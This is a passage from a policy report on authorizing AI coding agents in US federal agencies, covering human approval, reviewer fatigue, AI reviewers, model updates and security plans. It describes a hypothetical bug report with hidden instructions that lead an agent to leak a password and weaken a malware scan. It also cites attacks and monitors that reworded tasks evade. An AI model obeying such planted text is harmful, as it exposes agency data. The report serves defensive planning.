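An ISSO can expect a lot of the person who decides whether to merge an agent's change. Under the insider model, that person's approval replaces the screening that an agency cannot carry out on an AI model. Under the privileged-user model, it adds judgment that a valid token cannot provide, and under the untrusted-software model it is the last check on code that has left the sandbox. Before an AO accepts approval in any of these roles, someone has to find out how often approvers catch the problems they are meant to catch. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they often miss them, especially when they approve single commands.

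### What an assessor should ask for

Under NIST's *compensating controls* entry, human approval counts as a compensating control only if it gives "equivalent or comparable protection" to the baseline control it replaces. The previous revision of SP 800-53, reproduced in *tailoring baseline security controls*, requires the team to record in the security plan why it dropped a control and the responsible officials to approve the reason.

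An assessor therefore needs to know which control the approval replaces and what failure that control prevents. Code review before a merge cannot make up for missing boundary protection, because a password can leave the network before any code reaches the reviewer. The assessor should also see proof that the code server blocks unapproved changes and, to preserve separation of duties, that the approver is not the developer who directed the agent.

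The hardest thing to show is that the approvers notice problems, because an approval log records only that they clicked "approve". The agency could plant harmful changes in the review queue, block them from being merged, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. SP 800-53 sets no minimum rate, so the AO has to decide whether the result is comparable to what the missing control would have done.

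### Before the action, before the merge, or afterwards

| When the person decides | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | A command that deletes data or sends a secret out | Harm spread over several innocent-looking commands, or hidden in a script that a command runs |
| Before each merge | Faulty code, an unfamiliar library, an edited build script | Anything the agent did during its session that left no mark on the code |
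| After the work is finished | Failures in use, and patterns across many changes | Rare or well-hidden flaws, and any harm that nobody can undo |

Only the first kind of approval can stop a leak, since nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. In the Cline case, a merge reviewer would have had nothing to review, because the flaw let an attacker run code inside the job that read bug reports.

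Reviewing outcomes takes the least time per change. *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook from the Department of War (the name the US Defense Department now uses), recommends it for large teams of agents, where no person could follow every step. Before the agents start, the human team defines the expected results and the conditions for calling in a person. This approach seems reasonable for documentation, which is easy to restore, but much less so for code that decides who gets paid.

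### Permission prompts

Agents that ask for approval before acting do so so often that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

Most commands are harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

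The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its own classifier, a program that checks each command automatically. But even if an agency's developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. However, the test commands were obviously dangerous, unlike those a competent attacker would use. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked 80% of the time in the mode that relies on this classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

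An assessor cannot assume that approval prompts will appear. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organization, but the assessor should check whether developers can switch out of it.

The rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at decisions when they are fewer and larger, though a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. An ISSO could reserve prompts for a few actions, such as publishing software or changing access rules, and rely on the sandbox for the rest.

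### Review before merging

A proposed change gives a reviewer more to work with than a single command, but agents produce many changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Compared with early 2025, the number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

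The company reversed changes no more often than before. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but weak evidence against a planted backdoor, because the company would not reverse a backdoor until someone found it.

Habit, like workload, may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in open-source projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of the reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study could not rule out that the agents had improved, and better code would explain both the higher approval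 rate and the drop in comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies disagree on whether reviewers accept agents' changes more or less often than people's.

Many agent-written changes have no recorded human review. Counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) imply that about 39% of 33,596 such changes in popular repositories had any recorded review. Of the reviewed changes, 58.77% were reviewed only by agents and 10.14% only by people. A maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, but an assessor can't count a review that left no evidence.

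Labeling a change as AI-written probably won't make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. Stating that the author had used AI did not bias the ratings, but the author's seniority did. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports that reviewers spent longer on code with an AI label but did not scrutinize it more closely.

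Explanations seem to sway people. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of AI-written security fixes. Participants favored fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw. Some switched to the fix they had first turned down after the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written it. The experiment measured preference, not the ability to spot defects. Still, an agent can write a fluent explanation of a wrong change, so a reviewer would do well to read the code before the description.

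None of these studies measured how many defects a busy reviewer misses in agents' changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes older research that links both large changes and time pressure to missed defects and advises against reading more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a 15-minute review covers 50 lines, while the median AI-written change at the company He and colleagues studied had 66.

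### A hundred hours a day

Suppose an agency runs 40 agents, each agent opens 10 changes a day, and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change. The 400 reviews take 100 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate on this work for four hours a day, the agency needs 25 reviewers. If each change is instead 66 lines long and reviewers read 200 lines an hour, the reviews take 132 hours a day and the agency needs 33 reviewers.

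Few agencies have people to spare to approve what agents do. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. The cutbacks affected contract support as well as staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, not coding agents specifically. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and to work without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analyzed its networks and has a buffer zone between its systems and the outside. The department would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping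 humans in the loop.

Rojas's conditions are close to the untrusted-software model. An agency that takes this position has to show that the confinement and monitoring work, because it can no longer list human approval as a compensating control. Keeping the approval step on paper without the staff to carry it out would be worse. The DoW playbook calls this "compliance theater" and tells teams to track how much their reviewers review against how much the agents produce.

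Sorting changes by risk reduces the hours spent on review. Suppose 60% of the 400 changes are low-risk, such as corrections to documentation, and people read only one in ten of those. Another 30% get the usual 15 minutes of review. The remaining 10% affect logins, payments, build scripts or the agent's own instruction files.

| Risk | Changes a day | Hours, if high-risk changes get one 15-minute review | Hours, if high-risk changes get two 30-minute reviews |
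|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| High | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 46 | 76 |

So sorting cuts the work by more than half, but an agency that then gives the dangerous changes proper attention uses up much of the saving. The result also depends heavily on what share of changes count as low-risk. If only 20% do, and the rest of the first calculation stays the same, the total is 82 hours.

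Meta already sorts changes this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a system that checks what kind of author a change has and whether it touches excluded code, estimates how likely it is to cause an incident, and passes it to an AI reviewer. A change that clears every stage can go in without human review. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approves about 60% of the eligible ones, a smaller share of all changes. Changes that went through the system cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and Meta reverses them a third as often. But the system selects the safest changes, so one would expect low rates even if the automated review contributed nothing.

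Meta's risk score mainly predicts accidents, but an accreditor also has to consider attackers. Someone who has hijacked an agent will try to make a harmful change look like a formatting fix. The sorting rules should depend on facts the agent can't disguise, such as which files the change touches, and the agent should not help set the rating. A defense team may have less freedom to skip reviews, because defense rules require them.

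### Automated reviewers

An agency can have a second AI model read every change, including those that no person will see. The model does not get tired, and it costs little. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The 270 reviews by the largest model, Opus, cost $23.30, so 400 a day would cost about $35.

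AI reviewers can help the agency filter out wrong changes, but it can't depend on them to stop those changes. Of the 90 changes, 55 were wrong even though they had passed the usual tests, and every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of those. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes. The miss rate may be overstated, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers, so they have little reason to make such reviewers look bad.

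Automated reviewers can also create work for people, who have to read suggestions before dismissing them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions AI agents made in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those from humans.

More seriously, the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer. Using a reviewer from a different company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56.

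In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten. If their errors were independent, 1% of harmful changes would get past both. A correlation of 0.56 adds 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, raising the figure to about 6%. The second reviewer still helps, but far less than the agency might assume. The 6% is only a rough guide, because comparing two answers is a different task from finding a flaw in code.

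*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) ran a test closer to the task, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found only 56.7%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable model rather than from combining two different ones.

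Ordinary scanners and tests also have blind spots, but they do not follow instructions hidden in a comment, as an AI reviewer might. It makes sense to run them first, then the AI reviewer, and to have a person give the approval wherever the security plan counts it as a compensating control. An objection from the AI reviewer can send a low-risk change to a person for review, but high-risk changes should stay in human review even if the AI reviewer approves them.

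## When does a change to the agent call for a new authorization?

The evidence behind an authorization goes out of date, whether it concerns a reviewing model's catch rate or a coding agent's resistance to prompt injection. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, on the problem with an ATO: "Everything is like a snapshot in time." Software changes with every patch, but a coding agent can also change without anyone installing anything, and the ISSO may not hear about it.

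### What can change after the AO signs

| What changes | Who controls it | Would the ISSO know? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agency if it fixes the version, otherwise the vendor | Usually, but perhaps only afterward |
| Instruction files | Anyone who can write to the repository | Only if the repository sends an alert |
| Connected tools | Developers, and whoever operates each tool | Only if developers need approval to add one |
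| Permissions | The agency's account administrators | Yes, if account management works |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Rarely |
| Vendor's safeguards | The vendor | Not necessarily |

The runtime's settings specify which model the agent uses. If they specify an exact version, the agent keeps that version until someone at the agency edits the setting or the vendor retires the model. If they specify a general label such as "latest", the vendor decides when the agent switches models. An ISSO should find out early which kind of setting the developers use.

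Tools can also change after approval. A developer may connect the agent to a bug tracker in a few minutes, and the tracker's operator can later reword the description of how to use it. Because that description is part of the model's text input, new wording can change what the agent does.

Stored memory is the hardest item to control. Some agents save notes during one session, such as how to run a project's tests, and read them at the start of the next. If a hidden instruction gets into those notes, it can affect later sessions even after someone has deleted the text it came from. The agency can limit this by erasing the notes after each session or by keeping them in a file that a person reviews.

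Changes to a vendor's safeguards can alter an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War, describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. The agency noticed the problem because its work stopped, but it probably would not have noticed if a safeguard had become weaker.

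### Change control, impact analysis and monitoring

Three controls in SP 800-53 deal with changes. Under configuration change control (CM-3), which begins at the moderate baseline, the agency decides which types of change to control. It then reviews the security impact of each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. If the ISSO lists only software packages and firewall rules, changes to instruction files and memory won't go through this review. CM-3 also depends on the agency being able to reject a change, which it can't do if the vendor has already switched the model.

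Every system requires an impact analysis (CM-4) before a change is made. For ordinary software, an analyst can compare the old and new code, or at least read the release notes. A new model differs from the old one in billions of numbers, and an analyst who compares them learns little about how the agent will behave, so the analysis has to rely mainly on tests.

Continuous monitoring (CA-7) also applies at every level. The agency chooses what to measure and how often, and reports the results to the responsible officials. These measurements aren't limited to settings and patches, so the ISSO can include how often the agent tries an action that its permissions forbid.

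An agency reconsiders an authorization when a change is significant. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* quotes NIST, which defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". By that test, a new line in an instruction file that permits the agent to install any package could be more significant than a new model version.

The definition leaves room for disagreement. Carroll describes a hypothetical program manager who has software updates ready and an AO whose staff have no time to reassess the system. The manager can interpret "significant" narrowly and release the updates, or leave users without needed fixes for months.

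A model update can be significant even if every other setting stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. An agency might switch its coding agent from the first model to the second by editing one line of configuration, but its earlier evidence that the sandbox could contain the agent would then be much weaker.

### A new hire, the same account holder or a new release

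Under the insider model, a model update resembles replacing an employee. The position and its risk rating stay the same, but the agency has to screen the new employee and might put them on probation. The analogy fits fairly well, because the California court found that a new Claude model completely replaces the old one. The old model's good record therefore counts for less. The analogy breaks down over scale, since an update replaces every copy at once.

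Classifying the agent as a privileged user gives the agency no reason to act when a new model replaces the old one. The account keeps the same name, owner and permissions, and its certificate identifies the runtime rather than the model, so there would be nothing to review under account management (AC-2). The permissions still limit what the new model can reach, but the person who delegated authority to the agent may have done so because the old model was reliable. An ISSO can address this by recording the model version in the account register and suspending the account's riskier permissions until its owner accepts the new version.

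The untrusted-software approach treats the update as a new release, so CM-3 and CM-4 apply directly. The agency tests the release in a separate environment, approves it and keeps the old version as a fallback. This is the most practical of the three approaches, as long as the team doesn't treat the update like a routine patch. A patch usually changes a few known things, while a new model may handle the same bug report in ways its developer didn't intend or notice.

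### FedRAMP's notice periods

When a vendor hosts the model, notice of a new version may come through FedRAMP. Cloud providers used to need permission for significant changes, but FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they could notify customers instead. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, gives the reasoning that an authorization already includes authority to make most changes without first asking an authorizing official.

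The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), require the provider to classify each change.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
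| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, such as training on it | 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after verification |
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to a different class | Not available under these rules; requires a new assessment |

Providers have been able to adopt the rules since July 4, 2026. Those that already hold certifications based on SP 800-53 must follow them from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1.

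An agent that uses the "latest" label could therefore run on a new model for two weeks before the agency receives notice. The 40 agents in the earlier example, which open 400 changes a day, would open 4,000 in that time. An agency that has fixed the version avoids this, because its agent doesn't switch models when the vendor adds a new one.

The notice is useful for CM-4 because it has to include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, the plan for testing it and a copy of the provider's impact analysis. But a provider could plausibly classify a small adjustment to its safeguards as a normal improvement, and customers would then get no notice. The provider has to record how it classified the change, but it only has to show that record to FedRAMP. An ISSO whose security plan relies on a vendor's safeguard should make the contract require notice of any changes to that safeguard.

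Security is also an argument for the rules. The old approval process encouraged vendors to build separate government versions of their products, and these can fall behind. Carroll quotes an Amazon Web Services employee who said that lengthy authorizations make it harder for the company to give government customers its more secure designs. A new model may also resist prompt injection better, as Fable 5 did in Anthropic's coding tests, so an agency that waits for approval may be using a more vulnerable model in the meantime.

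### Vendor control in the Anthropic litigation

The Department of War has followed a stricter procedure for Claude models on its own systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department test each new model before they approve it for operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation.

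These facts mattered after the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. The company had refused to let the department use Claude for all lawful purposes, and an official warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behavior during military operations. On August 27, the California court set aside a designation made under a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It found no evidence that Anthropic could access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

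On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main reasoning. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority read the law to mean that a vendor can create a supply chain risk by manipulating a product, even without a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts.

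The two courts' views of vendor control are compatible. Anthropic can't change a model that the department already runs, but it determines how the next one will behave. An authorizing official (AO) can therefore remove the vendor's control over the current agent by locking its version, but the vendor will have determined how the agent behaves after the next update.

The same is true of other vendors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, set the kill switch aside at the May hearing and stressed that the model was unpredictable. The article notes that opacity isn't unique to Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for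 contractors.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case concerns which products the department may exclude, so its outcome will not settle when an agency that keeps using a product must reauthorize its system.

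### Authorization times and release dates

Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no benchmark for how long an ATO takes, either for the whole process or for any stage. Program managers tend to start counting when they award a contract, and AOs when they receive a complete package. The study's most specific figures come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, with timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. For projects that took over a year, respondents cited AO expectations that were unclear or hard to find.

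Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the software. Programs search for an AO with the right authority and enough time, and at least one defense program faced a backlog of more than a year. An AO may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. AOs also have a reason to wait, because they risk blame for a breach but have rarely had to answer for a delay. Congress tried to correct this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide timelines, appeals and written reasons for delays.

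Models change much faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.8 followed, and by August security researchers were attacking Opus 5. At about one replacement every three months, a dozen versions would come out during a 36-month project before its AO signed.

This comparison overstates the problem for updates. Carroll finds that the early obstacles mostly disappear after a first ATO, because the team knows its AO, has its credentials and understands what documents to provide. But the team still has to wait in the AO's queue. Even if a reauthorization took only three months, the next model would arrive as the AO approved the previous one. An agency that required reauthorization for every version would either run old models most of the time or find reasons to call each update insignificant.

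### Continuous authorization in defense

Continuous authorization is meant to break this cycle. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, set up an early version in 2018. Its authorization covered the development pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release software, so developers could release each update that passed those steps without seeking a new ATO.

The Defense Department formalized the entry conditions in 2024. According to Carroll, a system must demonstrate continuous monitoring of its security controls, active cyber defense (detecting and countering attacks as they happen), and DevSecOps practices, which build security checks into development. These conditions do not make a first ATO easier to get, and many programs will struggle to meet them. Continuous monitoring has been formally required since 2014, but Carroll concludes that agencies rarely achieve it and that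 AOs instead grant authorizations of one to three years. A department-wide overhaul announced in September 2025 emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring, but it is too recent to judge.

Continuous authorization suits the code a coding agent writes, because that code passes through the same checks as anyone else's, but it suits the agent itself less well. If the agent writes the tests, edits the build scripts or reviews other agents' work, it is part of the pipeline the AO approved. A model update then changes the checks as well as the code they examine. An agency can largely avoid this by preventing the agent from writing or editing tests and build scripts. Where a model reviews changes, the agency should treat a new version of that model as a change to the pipeline.

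### Testing for changes in behavior

Automated tools can easily confirm an agent's configuration by comparing the instruction files with their recorded hashes, listing the tools and permissions, and reporting the model version the runtime requests. CSET's study recommends that agencies exchange this evidence in OSCAL, a machine-readable format from NIST, instead of static documents that may be out of date before an authorizing official reads them.

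For a model on the agency's own servers, this evidence also helps identify why the agent's behavior changed. The undisputed evidence in the California case was that deployed models are static, although the memorandum against Anthropic warned of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as new data arrived. If the model's files have not changed, the cause must be something else, such as the agent's instructions, memory, tools or settings, or the material it reads. With a vendor-hosted model, the agency can't check the files and has to trust the vendor's version label.

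A new version needs tests of how the agent behaves. The agency can keep a set of typical tasks, some containing hidden instructions, and run it before every update and at regular intervals. Small sets will miss changes that matter. Suppose the old model obeys a hidden instruction in 0.5% of runs and the new one in 2%. In 200 runs, the agency would expect one failure from the old model and four from the new. If it raised an alarm at four or more failures, it would detect the worse model only about 57% of the time. With 1,000 runs and an alarm at 11 or more, it would detect the worse model about 99% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which real ones may not be.

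A fixed set of tests also becomes outdated as attackers invent new methods, and a model may recognize tests from its training. Once a system meets its most critical controls, Carroll recommends continuous attacks by AI agents instead of a checklist for the remaining controls. These attacks would reveal weaknesses that a fixed set misses, although Carroll acknowledges that the agents make mistakes and that people may trust them too readily. Automated evidence can therefore cover only the kinds of behavior that someone has thought to test or attack, and the sandbox and permissions have to limit the damage from any other behavior.

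An ISSO can avoid a dispute over what counts as "significant" at every release by agreeing with the AO in advance on limits for test results. If a new version keeps the same tools and permissions and its results stay within the limits, the ISSO could approve it and record the results. The decision would go to the AO if the results exceed the limits, if the agent gains access to production systems or more sensitive data, or if outside tests show that the new model is much better at breaking out of networks. If the vendor changes the model without warning, the agent could lose its ability to submit code until the tests have run again.

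## How would one agent's security plan read under each model?

The system security plan lists any limits the ISSO and the AO agree on. Its other entries depend on how the ISSO classifies the agent. The example below works through three versions of one plan. The agency, its system and its staffing figures are fictional.

### The agent and what it can reach

In this invented case, a federal agency runs a moderate-impact web portal where small organizations apply for grants. Anyone can report a bug through a public form. A developer assigns the report to a coding agent, which reads it, edits the portal's repository, runs the tests on a build runner (a server that builds and tests code) and opens a merge request, which it cannot merge itself. A vendor hosts the model, and the runtime is set to use the model's "latest" version.

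| | What the agent has before the ISSO restricts it |
|---|---|
| Credentials | A token that can read bug reports, write to side branches of one repository and open merge requests; the password to a test database; a key for the vendor's model service |
| Network reach | The code server, a package registry, the model service, the test database, and the public web through the agency's staff filter |
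| Data | The portal's source code, bug reports with attachments, and made-up grant applications that testers typed into the test database |

Real products have similar limits. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent opens merge requests in response to bug reports assigned to it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can write only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and the person who requested a change can't approve it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, it has access to one repository and receives only the secrets added for it. A firewall restricts its internet access by default, but customers can turn this off, so a security plan should record the actual setting.

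### Twelve controls in three plans

All twelve controls below are in the moderate baseline. "As written" means the agent meets the control on an ordinary reading. "Adapted" means the ISSO must substitute something for what the control expects. "No meaning" means nothing about the agent, classified that way, could satisfy or violate the control. Every plan lists the runtime in its software inventory, so the entries concern the agent itself.

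This agent might not meet NIST's definition of a privileged user, because it can't merge code or change security settings. The privileged-user plan still treats it as one, because the build scripts it edits run with the build runner's permissions.

| Control | Insider | Privileged user | Untrusted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Adapted: staff account process, with the developer as supervisor | Adapted: its own account, which closes when the owner leaves | As written: the build runner's existing service account |
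| AC-5, separation of duties | As written: it may write code but not approve or merge it | As written: its role excludes approving and merging | No meaning: only the people who use a tool have duties |
| AC-6, least privilege | As written: a junior developer's access to the project | As written: one repository, a one-hour token and the test database | As written: a disposable database for each session, and a token kept outside the sandbox |
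| AU-3, content of audit records | As written: the agent's name and its transcript | As written: the agent and the developer it acts for | As written: the job, who started it and the program versions |
| CM-4, impact analyses | No meaning: a new model is a new hire, not a system change | No meaning: a new model leaves the account unchanged | Adapted: behavior tests before each new model |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | No meaning: people don't go on a software list | No meaning: accounts don't either | Adapted: the list gives the exact model version as well as the runtime's hash |
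| IA-2, user identification | Adapted: a staff identity for something that isn't staff | As written: its own identity, tied to the developer | As written: each job tied to the developer who started it |
| PS-3, screening | Adapted: the vendor's tests, the agency's tests and a trial period | No meaning: the agency screens the account's owner | No meaning: the agency screens developers, not their tools |
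| PS-8, sanctions | No meaning: the agent has nothing to lose | No meaning: only the owner can face sanctions | No meaning: a program can't face sanctions |
| SC-7, boundary protection | As written: internal services, and the web through the staff filter | As written: the same | As written: the code server, a package store and the model service only |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Adapted: staff read sample transcripts and compare them with the assigned task | As written: alerts on unusual use of the account | As written: alerts on blocked connections and unexpected programs |
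| SI-10, input validation | As written: servers check its requests like anyone's | As written: the same | Adapted: a filter removes hidden characters from bug reports |
| **Total** | 5 as written, 4 adapted, 3 no meaning | 7 as written, 1 adapted, 4 no meaning | 6 as written, 3 adapted, 3 no meaning |

These counts only illustrate the method. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* has 1,014 active controls and enhancements, and a different twelve would give different totals. Leaving out awkward controls also improves the score. *Your NIST 800-53 Controls Already Cover AI Agents* (2026), from the security consultancy dig8ital, offers a "complete" mapping that covers 14 control families but omits personnel security. Without the personnel controls PS-3 and PS-8, the untrusted-software plan above would have one meaningless entry instead of three.

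All three plans mark boundary protection the same way, but the protection they give is very different. The moderate baseline blocks connections by default, and this agency makes an exception so its staff can use the web. An ISSO who treats the agent as a colleague or an account holder can extend that exception to it and still satisfy the control. The untrusted-software plan allows only three destinations. The practitioner blog trackr.live objects that nobody can honestly state an agent system's boundary, because "it depends on what the planner decides at runtime". The agent's decisions are equally unpredictable in all three plans, but under the untrusted-software plan they can't add a destination.

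The input validation control, SI-10, is easiest to satisfy under the models where it helps least. If the agent is an insider or an account holder, SI-10 covers what the agent submits to other systems, which the code server checks anyway. If the agent is software, SI-10 also covers what the agent reads, including any planted instruction. In a draft overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs check for malicious database commands. That may suit a model that reads sensor data, but a coding agent reads bug reports, which often include commands to show how to reproduce a fault. A strict filter would reject good reports.

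CSF Tools' *PS-3* lists screening in all three baselines, so the ISSO has to write an entry for it. In this agency, the personnel office screens people for every system, so the plan would normally record the control as inherited. In the insider plan, that would imply the office had screened the agent. The ISSO instead needs what NIST calls a hybrid control, in which the personnel office screens people and the system owner tests the agent. NIST warns that hybrid controls can create risk if it is unclear who is responsible for each part.

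### A planted instruction in a bug report

Someone reports through the public form that attachments won't upload. The steps for reproducing the fault include hidden requests for the agent to send the test database password to an outside address and to let files with a certain name skip the portal's malware scan. The developer skims the report and assigns it to the agent, which tries to do both.

Under the insider plan, the password leaks because the agent can use the web. Someone reading sample transcripts under SI-4 may notice the leak days later. AC-5 prevents the agent from merging its change to the malware scan, but a reviewer still has to recognize the change as harmful. The developer is accountable for the incident as the agent's supervisor.

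The password also leaks under the privileged-user plan. The agent needs it to run the tests, so AC-6 allows the access, and reading it doesn't look unusual enough to trigger an alert. The response is faster, however, because the log identifies both the agent and the developer, and the account's owner can suspend the agent without disrupting anyone else. The owner is accountable for what the agent did, even though a stranger wrote the instruction.

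In the untrusted-software plan, SC-7 blocks the outside address and SI-4 raises an alert. Copilot's firewall works similarly. When it blocks a connection, GitHub adds a warning to the merge request, where a reviewer can see it. The agent could still paste the password into its merge request, but the password works only on a database that disappears after the session. The plan's weak point is that the agent shares the build runner's service account, so security staff can't disable that account without stopping every build. The system owner must answer for the incident.

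The change to the malware scan reaches the reviewer in every plan, but busy reviewers miss such changes. An automatic check might catch some of them. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tested a program that checks whether a task one agent gives another still fits the user's original request. After tuning on 190 government examples, the program caught 88.3% of malicious tasks, but only 13% of those an attacker had skillfully reworded. Fixed limits on what the agents could do still held, which is a reason to work on limits before trying to detect intent.

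### An honest error that deletes data

A test fails because old records have built up in the test database. The agent writes and runs a script to delete them, but the script also deletes the made-up applications that testers spent three weeks typing in. Nobody attacked the agent, and it was trying to do its job.

AC-6 doesn't prevent this in the insider or privileged-user plan. Tests routinely add and delete records, so the agent needs permission to delete, and that permission covers valuable records as well as old ones. SI-4 might detect the deletion, but the testers may well notice first. The insider plan's transcript helps explain why the agent ran the script, while the privileged-user plan's log shows which developer it was working for. The data is gone unless someone made a backup, and a control outside the twelve covers backups. The supervising developer must answer for the loss under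 the insider plan, and the account's owner under the privileged-user plan. Either could fairly object that the agency shouldn't have given the agent a shared database.

In the untrusted-software plan, AC-6 prevents the loss because the script runs on a disposable database. But the script is now in the merge request. If a reviewer accepts the request and someone later runs the script on the live portal, it could delete real applications. The system owner is accountable for that risk.

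### A vendor model update

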